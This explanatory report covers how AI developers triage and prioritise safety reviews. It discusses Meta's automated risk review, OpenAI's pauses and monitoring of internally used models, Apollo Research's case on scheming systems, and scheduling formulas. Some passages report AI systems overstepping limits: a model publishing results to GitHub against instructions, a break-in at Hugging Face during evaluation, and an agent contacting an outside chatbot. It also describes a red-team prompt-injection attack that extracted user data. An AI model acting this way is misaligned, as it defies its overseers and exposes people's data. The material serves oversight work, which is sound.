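Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report in an interview with IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. But he confirmed that product teams would submit a questionnaire and receive an instant decision. According to Sherman, experts write down the answers to recurring questions in advance, and software applies them. A person takes over if the software flags a problem or the written rules don't cover an issue. In a post quoted by The HR Digest, Sherman argues that automation also increases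 reliability because it leaves less room for human error.

Much of this dispute is about whether software that applies a human rule is making a decision, but it matters more in practice whether anyone reviews a low-risk launch before release. Sherman gave the example of a product that passes through automated data-deletion rules "before reaching a final human review". According to the slide NPR describes, many launches would have no such review. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), a later report on Meta's staff cuts, supports NPR on this point. It says that low-risk updates would be reviewed automatically and audited by people afterwards, while people would still review products with high or novel risks.

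By March 2026 Meta was openly using AI for the first pass in most reviews. Protti writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the company wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", which is close to what NPR had reported. He also mentions experts "double checking", which could mean that they look at every case or only at a sample.

The AI system can also fill in key documents for the product team, find the requirements that apply, and scan proposals for gaps while engineers are still writing the code. This should save a lot of time and may catch problems earlier. But if one system drafts the description of a launch and then assesses it, a single misunderstanding can affect both steps. Suppose it reads a design document and misses that the travel assistant stores card numbers. It will leave them out of the description and then find no payment risk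 in the assessment, so comparing the two documents won't reveal the mistake.

In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the advocacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) object more broadly that AI reproduces patterns in its training data, so a system trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve the same kinds of harmful product. They add that the system couldn't identify new risks, and that identifying them is a major purpose of a risk assessment.

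The first part of the argument is sound if Meta trains a model on its old decisions, but Sherman described rules that people had written. Those rules can still be as permissive as the executives who approve them. The second part is too strong, because in the Hugging Face break-in an AI system found software flaws that nobody had listed. But predicting how teenagers will use a chatbot is a different skill, and Meta has not published evidence that its system is good at it.

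There is also a reasonable case for automating the routine work. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that people can only do so much in a given time and that automated flags could reduce duplicated effort. She added that people need to check the systems.

### The orders behind Meta's reviews

Meta must keep reviewing its products. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, settled charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, over its handling of users' information. In 2019 the government accused it of violating that settlement, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept much more detailed rules (Protti, 2020, *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy*).

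Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), the company must conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice. It must also record the review's outcome, for example approval only with certain safeguards.

Under the order's simple form of triage, the company must write a fuller report, called a Privacy Review Statement, for any launch that presents a material risk to privacy. The order's examples include completely new products, products for minors, and products that use health, financial or biometric information. The statement must describe the data, the risks and the safeguards, and list any other known safeguards the company rejected, with the reason for rejecting each. This list helps an outside assessor, who might otherwise see only the safeguards the company adopted.

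Every quarter, Meta's designated compliance officers must send the chief executive and an independent assessor all the new statements and a list of all privacy decisions. The FTC can ask for a copy. The assessor also examines the whole privacy programme every two years for twenty years, and cannot rely primarily on what management tells it. One of the compliance officers must be the chief privacy officer for product, the post Protti held when the automation began. Meta can remove that person only if a majority of an independent board committee agrees.

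The clause on privacy reviews doesn't require a human to conduct them, so automating them doesn't obviously breach the order, as long as they still assess the risks and safeguards. The order also covers only part of what Meta now calls Risk Review. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to stop eating, the mandated privacy review deals with what happens to her data, and any wider protection has to come from other laws or Meta's own policies.

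The FTC was not satisfied with how Meta carried out the order. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause*, the assessor found in the first report that Meta had the foundations of an effective privacy programme but needed to do substantial additional work. The FTC proposed going beyond the review of individual launches by barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps.

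Meta (2024) replied that it had complied with the requirements for the programme and that the regulator was confusing gaps with ineffectiveness. It also denied that the FTC could change the settlement without its consent, and the regulator issued a decision on that question in January 2025. The assessor's findings date from 2020 and 2021, when people still did nearly all the reviews. They show that the process had serious problems then, but not whether automation has since made it better or worse.

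One of the FTC's examples also shows the limits of asking a product team what its product does. Facebook told parents that children using Messenger Kids, its app for children under 13, could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved. Coding errors in 2018 and 2019 let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents hadn't approved. A product team could have honestly described the intended design on a questionnaire and still been wrong about what the app did. Tools that inspect the code, as Meta says its new system does, are more likely to catch this kind of mistake.

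### The staff cuts of October 2025

Several outlets reported in October 2025 that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation, but they relied on a few original reports. Business Insider obtained a memo in which Protti told staff that automation meant the company didn't need as many roles in some areas. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) relays that report without giving the number of job cuts. The Week, drawing on the New York Times, puts the number at more than 100 and adds that most of the people who lost their jobs reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks.

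The main claim seems well supported, though reports differ on some details. CPO Magazine dates the memo to 29 October, which can't be right because Shibu wrote about it on the 23rd. Some readers may have confused these cuts with the roughly 600 jobs Meta eliminated in its AI division the same week. The Week treats the two as separate, while Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* leaves open whether the 600 included the risk cuts. None of these reports gives the total number of risk staff, so it is impossible to tell from them what share of its reviewers Meta cut.

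Radical Compliance also cautioned that the quoted parts of the memo mentioned automated processes rather than AI, and that a company which had hired heavily in the early 2020s might have had other reasons for cutting jobs. That reading was fair at the time, but it is less persuasive since Protti's 2026 account, which puts AI at the core of the programme. Either way, with fewer people to review launches, more depends on whether the software correctly classifies a launch as low-risk.

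### Missed launches and false alarms

Neither company publishes how often its triage misclassifies a launch, but a hypothetical example can show which numbers would matter. Suppose a developer plans 1,000 launches, of which 50 are high-risk. Triage flags 90% of the high-risk launches and 10% of the others for expert review.

| | Flagged for experts | Passed automatically | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
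| High-risk launches | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other launches | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The experts now have 140 launches to review instead of 1,000. About two thirds of the 140, or 95 launches, are false alarms, and their product teams wait for a review they didn't need. Five high-risk launches go out without expert review.

In this example, triage missed one in ten high-risk launches, even though 99.4% of the developer's automatic approvals were correct. The approval figure is less informative because most launches were harmless to begin with. Software that approved all 1,000 launches without checking any of them would be right 95% of the time.

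The total also grows with the number of launches. At the same rates, 100 high-risk launches would get through if there were 20,000 launches a year. Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, but its real error rates could be much higher or lower than these invented ones.

The developer can audit some of the launches that passed, but a small random sample will probably miss all five high-risk ones. If auditors choose 5% of the 860 at random, they will examine 43 launches, and each high-risk launch has a 5% chance of being among them. On average, the audit finds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 high-risk launches, or one for every four audits. There is a 77% chance that a single audit finds none.

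A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that triage is working. If triage had missed 20 high-risk launches instead of five, an audit of 43 would still find nothing about 35% of the time. Auditors would need to examine about 45% of the launches that passed to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the original five. That would be nearly 390 launches, more than twice as many as the experts initially reviewed.

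The developer could instead make triage more sensitive. Suppose stricter rules flag 98% of high-risk launches and 30% of the others. Triage then misses only one high-risk launch, but the experts have 334 launches to review. Catching each of the four additional high-risk launches takes nearly 50 extra reviews. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad it would be to miss those four.

Microsoft made a similar choice on a smaller scale when it tested an image generator. Its team found that the model sometimes added children to pictures when nobody had explicitly asked for them. The team adjusted the safety filter to block more of these images and accepted some false positives because the potential harm was serious. The same reasoning seems sensible for triage, with a lower bar for flagging a product for children than a spreadsheet tool.

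Random audits are still useful because auditors can pool several years of results to estimate how often triage fails, and a product team has more reason to answer carefully if it knows somebody may check. However, an audit after launch can't protect people who have already used the product. The figure of 0.25 also assumes that auditors recognise a high-risk launch when they see one. If they only reread the questionnaire, they will be relying on the same answers that led the software to misclassify the launch.

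## How do developers review models that only their own staff use?

Product teams fill in an intake questionnaire when they want to launch something. Engineers may start using a new model to write their own code without a launch, in which case nobody fills in the form. In 2025, some developers promised much less review for this kind of use than for a public release. OpenAI tightened its rules in 2026 after unreleased models misbehaved inside the company. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own posts and press reports about them.

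### Why internal use waited

Developers don't publish their review queues, so outsiders have to infer from incentives and written rules why internal use came late.

A public release has a date, and product managers, sales staff and customers are waiting for it, so somebody presses the reviewers to finish. Internal use can begin much more informally. A few researchers try a model, their colleagues hear that it is good, and a month later a whole department may depend on it. Blocking the model at that point is harder than delaying it before anyone has used it, because the reviewer would be taking away a tool people already use.

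Internal use also has no outside users to protect, which is a good reason to review it later for some risks. Much of a frontier framework concerns misuse by outsiders, such as someone who wants help making a pathogen, and a developer's employees are a smaller group that the company has screened. The lack of outside users is a poor reason to delay review for the risk that the model does something harmful on its own, because that can happen whoever gave it the task.

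Internal use benefits the reviewers' colleagues, and sometimes the reviewers themselves, who may use the same model to run their tests. It also benefits executives, because research goes faster. The staff asking for permission and the executives granting it may therefore both want the use approved.

OpenAI's written rules treated internal use similarly. The 2025 Preparedness Framework generally required only security controls during development for models below the Critical level. The main exception was the clause on large-scale internal use, which OpenAI and its critics later interpreted differently in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

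### Apollo Research's case for reviewing it

In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued that this order was becoming dangerous. In their account, a developer's most advanced systems will be used inside the company first, and their most valuable use may be AI research, since researchers are a developer's scarcest and most expensive staff. A company that automates research could pull further ahead of its rivals, which gives it a reason to keep its best systems for itself. Some systems might then never be released, so a rule triggered by public release would never apply to them.

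The report focuses on two harms. In the first, a company unknowingly uses a scheming system (one that covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend) to automate AI research, perhaps including safety research. The company would then rely on that system to help build and check its successors. In the second, a company gains so much power from its internal systems that it can disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders notice.

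Both harms were forecasts, and the report acknowledges that the public had no evidence on whether companies were using powerful models internally with minimal scrutiny. Its proposals cover only highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, because a small specialised model used in-house seldom poses a severe risk. This limit matters for allocation because a developer that had to examine every internal script and classifier would have little time left for the models that worried Apollo.

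For models that only staff use, the report recommends testing for scheming before internal use, limiting access to people who need it, and showing a system card to selected staff and government agencies before the internal deployment. It also proposes an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team to supervise decisions and enforce the rules. Dedicated reviewers would not have to divide their attention between internal models and product launches. However, a developer would probably have to recruit them from the same small pool of experts who review its public releases.

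The prediction that developers would keep some models internal looks stronger now than in 2025. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November 2026 that some unreleased models might never reach the public. The options under discussion included keeping future frontier models internal or stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company had announced such a decision for its whole next generation of models.

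### What the companies said in 2025

In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked developers what safety testing they required before deploying a frontier model widely among their own staff. OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part.

OpenAI answered by restating the rule for Critical models in its Preparedness Framework, and did the same when the survey asked about specific safeguards for internal use. It may still have tested its less capable models before staff used them, but it didn't mention a requirement to do so in either answer.

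The other companies' answers varied widely. One had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another said it required the same effort as for external deployment. One company had completed testing by outside experts only after broad internal deployment, while another had completed it beforehand. A third had completed only some of these tests beforehand, including those for scheming and cyberattack capabilities.

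Two companies said they restricted staff access to "helpful-only" models, which developers have not trained to refuse dangerous requests. One also logged all staff inputs and model outputs and kept the logs for at least 30 days. Neither selected the option of analysing all internal use for abnormal activity. Logs can help investigators after something has gone wrong, but keeping them doesn't count as review unless someone reads them.

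These are the companies' own accounts, and "the same effort" could mean a detailed examination or a light one. Even so, the answers show that the companies had no common rule about whether to review a model before or after staff began using it.

### OpenAI takes a model away from its staff

OpenAI disclosed an early reversal on 20 July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The reversal involved a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not covered.

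During one internal evaluation at OpenAI, staff told a model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those and published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leak seems to have done little harm, but it shows that a model without outside users can still affect people outside the company.

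OpenAI paused staff access to the model. It turned the model's failures into new tests, trained it to remember instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

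The replay was a sensible condition for restoring access, but it drew on failures OpenAI already knew about, so it gave little information about new kinds of failure. The company reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access.

OpenAI also gave much of the day-to-day reviewing to the employees using the model. When the monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who examines what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user is well placed to judge because she knows what she asked for, but she also wants the task finished. A central reviewer would know less about the task but would have less reason to dismiss the alert.

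OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so testing needs to continue through limited, monitored use. This is a good argument against relying on a single review before internal deployment, and for starting with a few users and being ready to stop. OpenAI still calls tests before deployment essential.

### Which work resumed first

The Hugging Face break-in happened the same month, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A review queue ordered by launch date would not have included it, because it had no launch date.

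OpenAI paused a large share of its internal work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any workload (a computing job such as a training run or an evaluation) that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. It later restored a more limited way of executing code and assessed each workload before letting it resume.

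This reversed the default used for ordinary product features. Under Meta's triage, a low-risk launch goes ahead unless something flags it, whereas at OpenAI in August, a workload stayed stopped until someone had assessed it. Stopping everything first disrupts much more work, but it protects against risks that nobody has yet learned to flag. Case-by-case assessment also let some research restart before OpenAI had finished rebuilding everything else.

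Separately, OpenAI paused internal activities involving the Astra model on 7 August until they met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By 18 August, only some Astra training and evaluations met the new standard.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first (alignment is the effort to make models behave as their developers intend). OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and meanwhile it was conducting smaller training runs and evaluations. Moving the safety researchers last would have delayed the evidence needed to restart everything else.

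Safety work can be dangerous even when it gets priority. The break-in happened during a safety evaluation, and testing a model's most harmful abilities can require giving it unusual freedom. OpenAI's order partly addresses this, because safety projects get early access to the secured environments but still have to run inside them. A priority rule also gives teams a reason to describe their projects as safety research, so somebody has to check that the description is accurate.

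| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What it did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed 20 July | Staff access to the long-running model | Built new tests and monitoring, then replayed past failures |
| After the July break-in | Frontier-model workloads in research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet | Assessed workloads individually |
| From 7 August | Internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Moved workloads to upgraded environments |
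| Disclosed 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | Strengthened and attacked its own research environments, and widened monitoring |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Investigated the cause and added two independent protections |

The September halt came after an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞, citing OpenAI's account, reports that the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking it three minutes later, and staff stopped the work after two and a half hours.

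In August OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes. It also expected its safety, security and research teams to pause any activity that had likely violated a critical security boundary, unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. In September the monitor comfortably met its target, but staff took much longer than their rule allowed, if that rule applied to the run. Faster detection won't help much if the person who gets the alert is unsure whether to stop an expensive training run.

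### A review before staff can use the model

By November, OpenAI had begun requiring models to pass a safety review before employees could use them for practical work.

Once the model leaves the research stage, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞. Before allowing this access, staff test the model's alignment and its monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can spot bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in ordinary work.

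OpenAI continues its review after staff get access by monitoring all internal use of its frontier models, particularly for models sending confidential data to places they shouldn't. Employees using Codex must generally turn on an automatic reviewer that judges potentially risky actions and refers them back to the user. OpenAI sets up its filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons the same way for employees as for the public, and no longer loosens them merely because it trusts its staff.

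Before a public release, reviewers run more tests, and outside experts also test the most capable models. Reviewers also go back over the alerts from the internal period. Internal use therefore provides evidence for the release decision, so it is worth reviewing carefully even if the only goal is a safe public launch.

Reviews of internal use used to be delayed partly because nobody was waiting for them. The new gate also changes this, since employees can't use the model until the review ends. That should help get the review scheduled, but it also puts reviewers under the deadline pressure they already face with public launches.

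There are still gaps in who reviews internal use. OpenAI doesn't promise to send every internal deployment to its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and it classes some staff use as research rather than deployment. For example, Apollo's 2025 report would count a new model as internally deployed when a researcher uses it inside an isolated environment, but OpenAI's scheme treats that use as research. OpenAI does apply strict controls at the research stage, partly because those models have not finished their safety training and partly because research can involve very large set-ups, such as 10,000 agents working on one mathematical problem.

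Employees and outsiders provide some further checks. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and SAG settles any disagreement about publishing it. The four outside assessors that OpenAI engaged in November are starting with training and internal use, the stages hardest to see from outside. Apollo's assignment includes examining any attempts at subversion during internal use, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

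### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic says its risk management begins during training and covers internal use as well as public releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that a spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly.

Exame reports that Anthropic postponed a stage of pretraining to strengthen safety and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Pretraining is the initial phase in which a model learns patterns from a large body of data. Both decisions came earlier in development than a review of staff use would. Suspending the tests was meant to reduce the risk of running them, but it also meant collecting less safety information.

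In August 2026, Anthropic also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This increased its capacity by taking engineers away from its products, whereas OpenAI divided a fixed capacity when it chose which workloads to move first. Not all of the engineers would have been working on internal use, and good product engineers aren't necessarily good safety reviewers. But much of the work that held up OpenAI's research in August was engineering, such as rebuilding environments and extending monitoring, which product engineers can plausibly help with.

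### What SB 53 asks

California's SB 53 treats internal use separately from deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally. It must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

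The law requires a developer to describe its process and report on it, but the developer doesn't need the state's permission before its staff use a model. The developer must also publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, but a model that never leaves the company doesn't require one.

The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's response to this law, applies to models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". For internal deployments, the concern is that a model could circumvent oversight. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable, but that is hard to judge. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, the category closest to this concern. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks of AI self-improvement. Reviewers therefore have a less settled scale for the main internal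 danger than for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### What the extra review costs

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. It hasn't quantified the delays, which also affect safety researchers because they use the same models and clusters as everyone else.

The resources needed for monitoring are clearer, since OpenAI estimates that it takes 20% more computing power. If a developer has a fixed amount of computing power for running models, 100 of every 120 units go to the work and 20 to monitoring it, so researchers get about a sixth less than they would without monitoring. The overhead varies between workloads, and 20% is OpenAI's estimate for its own system, so another developer might need more or less.

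Using compute for monitoring to save reviewers' time seems worthwhile when reviewers are the scarcer resource. A developer can buy more chips, but it can't quickly hire people who understand both a model and the code it is changing. Monitoring still requires some of those people's time. Suppose staff run 10,000 sessions a day, the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of them, and each alert takes half an hour to check. The 50 false alarms would take 25 hours a day to check, enough to occupy three full-time reviewers before they handled any real incidents. OpenAI made the first monitor for its long-running model conservative and has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

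How much a developer loses by pausing also depends on its competitors. In its essay proposing capability thresholds based on perplexity, OpenAI said that the September halt came at "a real competitive cost", as The Free Press Journal reports, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The company has an interest in presenting its caution as a sacrifice, but the problem is real, because rivals can see a postponed product launch much more easily than a pause in internal work. OpenAI wants shared standards so that more careful developers don't fall behind. For internal use, these standards would need a way to check what a competitor's staff are running before the competitor announces a product.

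## With limited reviewers, what should be reviewed first?

When OpenAI restarted its paused research in August 2026, it moved safety and alignment work into the secured environments first. A central review team has to make a similar choice whenever it has more launches waiting than it has time to review. The rules below come mostly from scheduling theory and simple arithmetic, and the example launches are invented.

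### Harm averted per hour

The simplest rule ranks launches by how much harm an hour of review can be expected to prevent:

priority = (p × H × d) ÷ c

Here p is the chance that the launch has a serious flaw, H is the harm the flaw would do if released, d is the chance that a review finds the flaw and gets it fixed, and c is the number of reviewer hours. p times H is the expected harm without a review, and d is the share of that harm a review would prevent. The units of H are arbitrary, but a launch with an H of 100 could do five times as much harm as one with an H of 20.

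| Launch | p | H | d | c (hours) | Harm averted | Harm averted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 0.2 | 100 | 0.5 | 400 | 10 | 0.025 |
| Memory feature | 0.1 | 20 | 0.6 | 40 | 1.2 | 0.030 |
| Minor change | 0.01 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

The memory feature ranks first because its review takes a tenth as long as the model's and prevents more than a tenth as much harm. The minor change ranks last even though its review is the quickest and the most likely to succeed, so a team that reviewed its easiest cases first would start with the lowest-priority launch.

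Suppose the team has 400 hours before all three launches. If it follows the ranking, it spends 40 hours on the feature and has 360 left, which isn't enough to review the model. It reviews the minor change instead and averts about 1.2 in total. If it had ignored the ranking and reviewed only the model, it would have averted 10.

The ranking fails because doing nine tenths of the model's review may not give nine tenths of the benefit. A team that runs out of time before testing the safeguards may have very little to show for its work. Computer scientists call the choice among indivisible items with a fixed capacity the knapsack problem. The textbook *Elements of Scheduling* (2020) gives a method for finding the best combination, and the work it takes grows with the number of items times the capacity. For 100 launches and 400 hours, that is about 40,000 small steps, which a computer finishes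 almost at once. A team without the software can compare its ranked list with the single most valuable review that fits and choose whichever averts more harm. This shortcut always averts at least half as much harm as the best combination.

Getting the numbers right is harder. If the model's p were 0.25 instead of 0.2, the model would score 0.031 and rank above the feature. Reviewers can estimate c from past reviews, and could estimate d by planting known flaws and counting how many their colleagues find. There is no comparable test for H. If the model's H were 10,000, which is not absurd when the harm is thousands of deaths, it would score 2.5 per hour, more than 80 times the feature's score. On a single list, frontier models would then nearly always come before features, and some features might never be reviewed.

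This is a good reason to give ordinary products their own reviewers. Separate reviewers also protect the time of the people who study catastrophic risks, which many small launches could otherwise take up. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm in its Preparedness Framework so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude.

Security specialists use a similar idea when they plan a red-team exercise. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends that teams first estimate each AI asset's value and its likelihood of exploitation, which roughly correspond to H and p. It also cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming, none of which reported this planning stage, though teams may do it without reporting it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team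 starts with the harms a product could cause and works back to possible attacks. For example, the team sees little point in attacking a small model with instructions in an encoding that the model can't read.

### Short tests before long ones

The formula treats each review as a single block of work, but reviewers often find the most in the first hours. Suppose the first 100 hours spent on the new model give reviewers a 0.3 chance of catching a serious flaw, and the other 300 raise it to 0.5. The first 100 hours avert 6, or 0.06 per hour, twice the memory feature's score. The other 300 avert another 4, or 0.013 per hour, less than half the feature's score.

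The team should therefore spend 100 hours on the model, then 40 on the feature, and return to the model if it has time. After the first 140 hours, it has averted 7.2, nearly three quarters of what the full 400-hour model review would avert. OpenAI's use of automated tests followed by occasional deep dives makes sense for the same reason.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar sequence for regulators, who under EU law must not impose burdens out of proportion to their purpose. It illustrates the sequence with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model the code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger because real attackers don't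 get such hints. If the model succeeds, evaluators can move on to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up, or to CyberGym, which has many more realistic cases and seems to be the most expensive.

This approach saves time only if dangerous models rarely pass the less burdensome test. Mougan and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have no established method for weighing the information from a test against its burden, which includes cost and intrusion into the company's business. This is a fairly candid admission, since the two lead authors work at the European AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. A review team that assigns an exact value to d therefore claims more precision than the field can support.

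### When the launch has to wait

So far, any launch the team didn't reach has gone ahead without review, but with blocking review it waits. If reviewers are equally careful whatever order they work in, the order affects only how long each product team waits, not how much harm gets through.

Smith's rule, from scheduling theory, is to divide the loss from each week's delay by the number of weeks the review will take, and start with the highest result. Suppose one launch needs a one-week review and loses 3 units of value for each week it waits, while another needs a four-week review and loses 8 units a week. They score 3 and 2, so the one-week review goes first.

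- Short review first: (1 × 3) + (5 × 8) = 43.
- Long review first: (4 × 8) + (5 × 3) = 47.

Doing the short review first delays the expensive launch by one week, at a cost of 8. Doing the long review first would delay the cheaper launch by four weeks, at a cost of 12, so putting the short review first saves 4. A team with one reviewer can find the cheapest order for its whole queue by comparing every neighbouring pair this way.

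Smith's rule still works fairly well when reviewers misjudge how long a review will take, as they often do. In *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times*, Ayalon and Cohen (2026) consider a single worker whose jobs each take between one and α times their estimated time. They prove that the sum of the jobs' completion times, weighted by importance, is at most √α times the lowest possible. If reviews take between one and four times as long as estimated, the total is therefore at most twice the lowest possible. They also prove that no fixed method can guarantee a better result if it can't interrupt a job once it has started.

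With several workers, Smith's rule can do up to about 21% worse than the best schedule even when every estimate is exact. Once estimates can be wrong by a factor of four or more, the guarantee is again √α. The proof assumes that all the jobs are available at the start and that everyone knows how much delay matters for each job. Neither assumption is very realistic for launches, because new ones keep arriving and the product team usually supplies the figure for delay. If one team exaggerates its figure threefold, its launch moves up the queue, though the order stays the same if every team does so.

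New arrivals can also keep a long review from ever starting. If a single reviewer gets a new one-week case every week, each with a delay cost of 3 a week, the four-week review always scores lower than the new case and never starts. Some computer operating systems solve the same problem by raising a job's priority the longer it waits. A review team could do this too, or set a maximum wait.

When reviews are non-blocking, harm affects the order again, because users already have the product while it waits. If harm builds up steadily, each week of waiting adds p × H × d in harm, where H is now the harm per week. Dividing this by the review time gives the original priority formula, which is therefore Smith's rule with harm as the weight on each week of delay.

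For example, suppose the new model and the memory feature are already in use, their harm is spread evenly over 50 weeks, and one reviewer works 40 hours a week. The feature takes one week to review and the model takes ten. If the reviewer starts with the feature, the harm that an immediate review could have prevented comes to about 2.22 by the end of both reviews. Starting with the model raises it to 2.26, so the formula gives the better order, but only by a small margin.

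When the team had only 400 hours, it lost nearly 9 by starting with the feature. So a team that may not have time for both should probably start with the model.

This reasoning fails when the harm could come all at once. If a flaw could let someone carry out a devastating attack on the first day, the model's place in a review queue that doesn't block release hardly matters. The developer should finish reviewing the model for such flaws before release.

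### Reviewing a shared part once

The formula also underrates work on components that many products share. Suppose ten features like the memory feature store what users tell them in the same database, and half the harm that a review of each feature would avert, or 0.6, comes from flaws in that database. A 100-hour review of the database would avert harm of 10 × 0.6 = 6, or 0.06 per hour. That is twice the score of a separate feature review. But the database may not be in the queue, because nobody is launching it.

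To find such cases, a developer needs to know which products depend on which components. Microsoft says its inventories of models and services make it easier to review components across its products. OpenAI similarly saves effort by reusing safeguards from one deployment in the next.

The saving covers only what the products share. Microsoft's red team found that applications running on the same model can be open to very different attacks. In one operation, the team used instructions in a language with little training data to identify an application's internal functions. It then planted instructions that made the model write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private user data. Testing the model alone would probably have missed this, since the attack depended on what the application let the model do. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that the same model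 poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

After reviewing a shared model, a team can reasonably skip the tests that would give the same result for every product, but not those that depend on how a product uses the model.

### Reserving time for unfamiliar risks

Reviewers estimate p from experience, so their estimates are worst for new kinds of launch. Suppose a team estimates p at 0.02 for an unfamiliar launch, with H at 50, d at 0.3 and c at 60 hours. The launch scores 0.005 per hour and goes near the bottom of the list. If the true p is 0.3, it should have scored 0.075 and gone to the top. Unless somebody reviews it anyway, the team may not discover the error until users are harmed.

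Using an average instead of the best guess helps. If the team thinks 0.02 and 0.3 are equally likely, the average is 0.16 and the score is 0.04, ahead of the memory feature. But the formula still leaves out what reviewers learn. They may have a low chance of finding a flaw in the first product of a new kind that they review, and a much better chance by the third.

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested some of these ideas on an airline customer-service agent. It took 824 recorded trials of 70 scenarios and compared several ways of choosing which trials to run under a limited budget. Each scenario had a fixed impact score, from 1 (looking something up) to 5 (an action that couldn't be undone). A method earned points in proportion to this score whenever it chose a trial in which the agent failed. The table compares the results with those of an "oracle" that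 knew the outcome of every trial in advance.

| How the method chose trials | Share of oracle's score, 50 trials | Share of oracle's score, 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios equally | 25% | 37% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66% | 70% |
| Highest impact × failure rate so far | 82% | 83% |
| Thompson sampling, with information about each scenario | 86% | 90% |

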